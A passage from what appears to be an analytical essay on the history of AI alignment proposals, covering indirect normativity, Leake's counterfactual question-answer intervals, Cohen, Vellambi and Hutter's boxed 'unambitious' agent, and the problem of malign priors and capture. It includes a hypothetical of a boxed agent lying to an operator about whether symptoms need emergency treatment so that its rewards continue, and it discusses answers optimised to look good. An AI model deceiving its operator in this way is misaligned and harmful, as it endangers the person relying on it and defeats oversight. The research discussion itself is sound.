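Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, proposed in 2022, is closer to the 2012 definition. A researcher receives a file containing a question and later saves another file containing an answer. A mathematical definition locates both files in a model of the world, then specifies what the second would have contained if the first had held a different question. Each answer can set up the next question, so many short intervals can replace one long reflection, and the result defines the AI's goal.

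The definition needs a prior over possible worlds to find the right files, and an impostor could take over at that step. Leake's version penalises programs that take a long time to run. In 2024, Leake described a malign prior as a major obstacle to designing an AI's goals, and suggested using the beliefs of an actual reasoner as the prior. This suggestion resembles Christiano's turn to human judgment in 2020, but Leake did not give up on a formal goal.

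Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed a different approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, first posted in 2019. Their agent answers questions for a human operator in a sealed room, and the operator gives it rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no more reward in it. An agent that understands this has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. But it might learn a mistaken model in which outside events affect its rewards, for example by changing the computer's memory. That model can make the same predictions as the correct one about everything that has happened so far.

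The three researchers tried to exclude these models by choosing the right prior, and they changed it twice. Cohen offered prizes for useful comments and gave the largest, $120, to Wei Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description. Christiano won $90 for describing the strange consequences of a prior based on program length. The first revision based the prior on the number of a machine's internal states instead. The version published in 2020 uses a third prior and relies on the assumption that, roughly, modelling the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room. The researchers also tested this assumption experimentally.

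Christiano thought a guarantee in the limit was easier to get than they suggested. He argued that a wrong model loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the right model's, so it can mislead the agent only a limited number of times. Cohen replied that this does not cover predictions about actions the agent never takes, because nothing tests them. Christiano's argument also assumes that nothing irreversible happens before the wrong models lose their influence, an assumption that capture could violate.

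Even a safe agent of this kind has limited uses. Dai described an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave the room and end the rewards. Christiano also objected that the agent gives answers that look good to a person, which are not always good answers. He expected to be "quickly left behind" in a world where other people have less restricted AI advisers.

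Christiano also asked why Cohen did not use a simpler method. Given an excellent model of physics and no concern about competitiveness, one could give the simulated human a long time to think. Christiano thought this would be more useful and have fewer safety risks. His proposal came seven years after the 2012 definition and is very close to it. It assumes a sound model of physics, so it does not address how to avoid capture. But it suggests that competitiveness had become his main objection to long simulated deliberation, if capture could be avoided.

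Cohen remains sceptical of capture. He and Hutter have since argued that training AI systems to imitate people probably would not cause an existential catastrophe, and they dispute Christiano's 2016 argument, among others.

Taylor does not fit either pattern neatly. She preferred predictions that people can test and wrote at length about capture, but in 2017 she explained why she had stopped working on a MIRI agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. If trainable schemes were the obvious response to concern about priors, that concern should have led her to settle on them, but it did not.

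These researchers show that someone who worries about priors can try to build a better one. They are a small, self-selected group, so we can't infer from them what usually happens to people who accept the argument. Christiano differed from Cohen in how much he cared about competitiveness, and from Kosoy in how much he wanted direct feedback.

### How strong each explanation is

The case that fear of capture was decisive can be made without the 2016 essay. On this account, Christiano knew from 2011 that the simplest description of a person might describe someone else, and he never found a fix for the human model. By 2013 he had accepted a related argument about blackmail. In 2014 he proposed a scheme in which people could at least check some of the predictions. In 2020 he made finding a better prior his "plan A".

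Practical concerns and fear of capture may also overlap. A definition that needs a trustworthy prior is impractical if nobody has one. Christiano could have had this in mind when he gave practical reasons, even if he did not mention hostile agents.

If Christiano had had a provably safe prior in 2013, the human model would have been faithful, but an early AI might still have been unable to reason about the definition. Nobody could have trained the AI on correct answers or compared its guesses about the person's conclusions with the real ones. The modelled person might still have lost touch with the real world. Christiano stated versions of all these objections, and together they seem enough to explain why he looked for something else.

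The case that fear of capture was secondary is therefore stronger for 2014 than for 2020, when he explicitly gave capture as a reason, though only one of two. A secondary role in 2014 also explains why he moved so quickly towards learning from examples and why he had not considered whether ALBA shared the earlier weakness.

Christiano arguably never abandoned indirect normativity. "Facilitate indirect normativity" is the first advantage listed in the 2014 essay on Arbital. A year later, he still thought that an explicit process of reflection was more promising than inferring values from behaviour. In the discussion with Kosoy, he described his approach as letting reflection continue until it had "converged adequately".

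His view had changed little by the time of the exchange with Dai. He said that approaches that avoid indirect normativity seemed to escape its problems only by "being very vague about what 'values' means". In the interview with Filan, he worries whether humanity will be happy with the people it becomes. A society that reflects badly may end up content with its conclusions, and nobody outside it can tell it to try again. Idealized reflection was supposed to solve this same problem, but now real people have to do the reflecting.

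Other researchers did see a break. Dai asked Kosoy whether she was comparing her plan with Christiano's "indirect normativity" or with his "current 'act-based' approach". The two differ substantially, because an act-based agent does not try to maximise the result of an endless deliberation. If indirect normativity means giving an AI that result as its goal, Christiano stopped proposing it as a practical design in 2014. He returned to it in 2021, but told Dai that he mostly meant to clarify what kinds of honest answers an alignment scheme would need.
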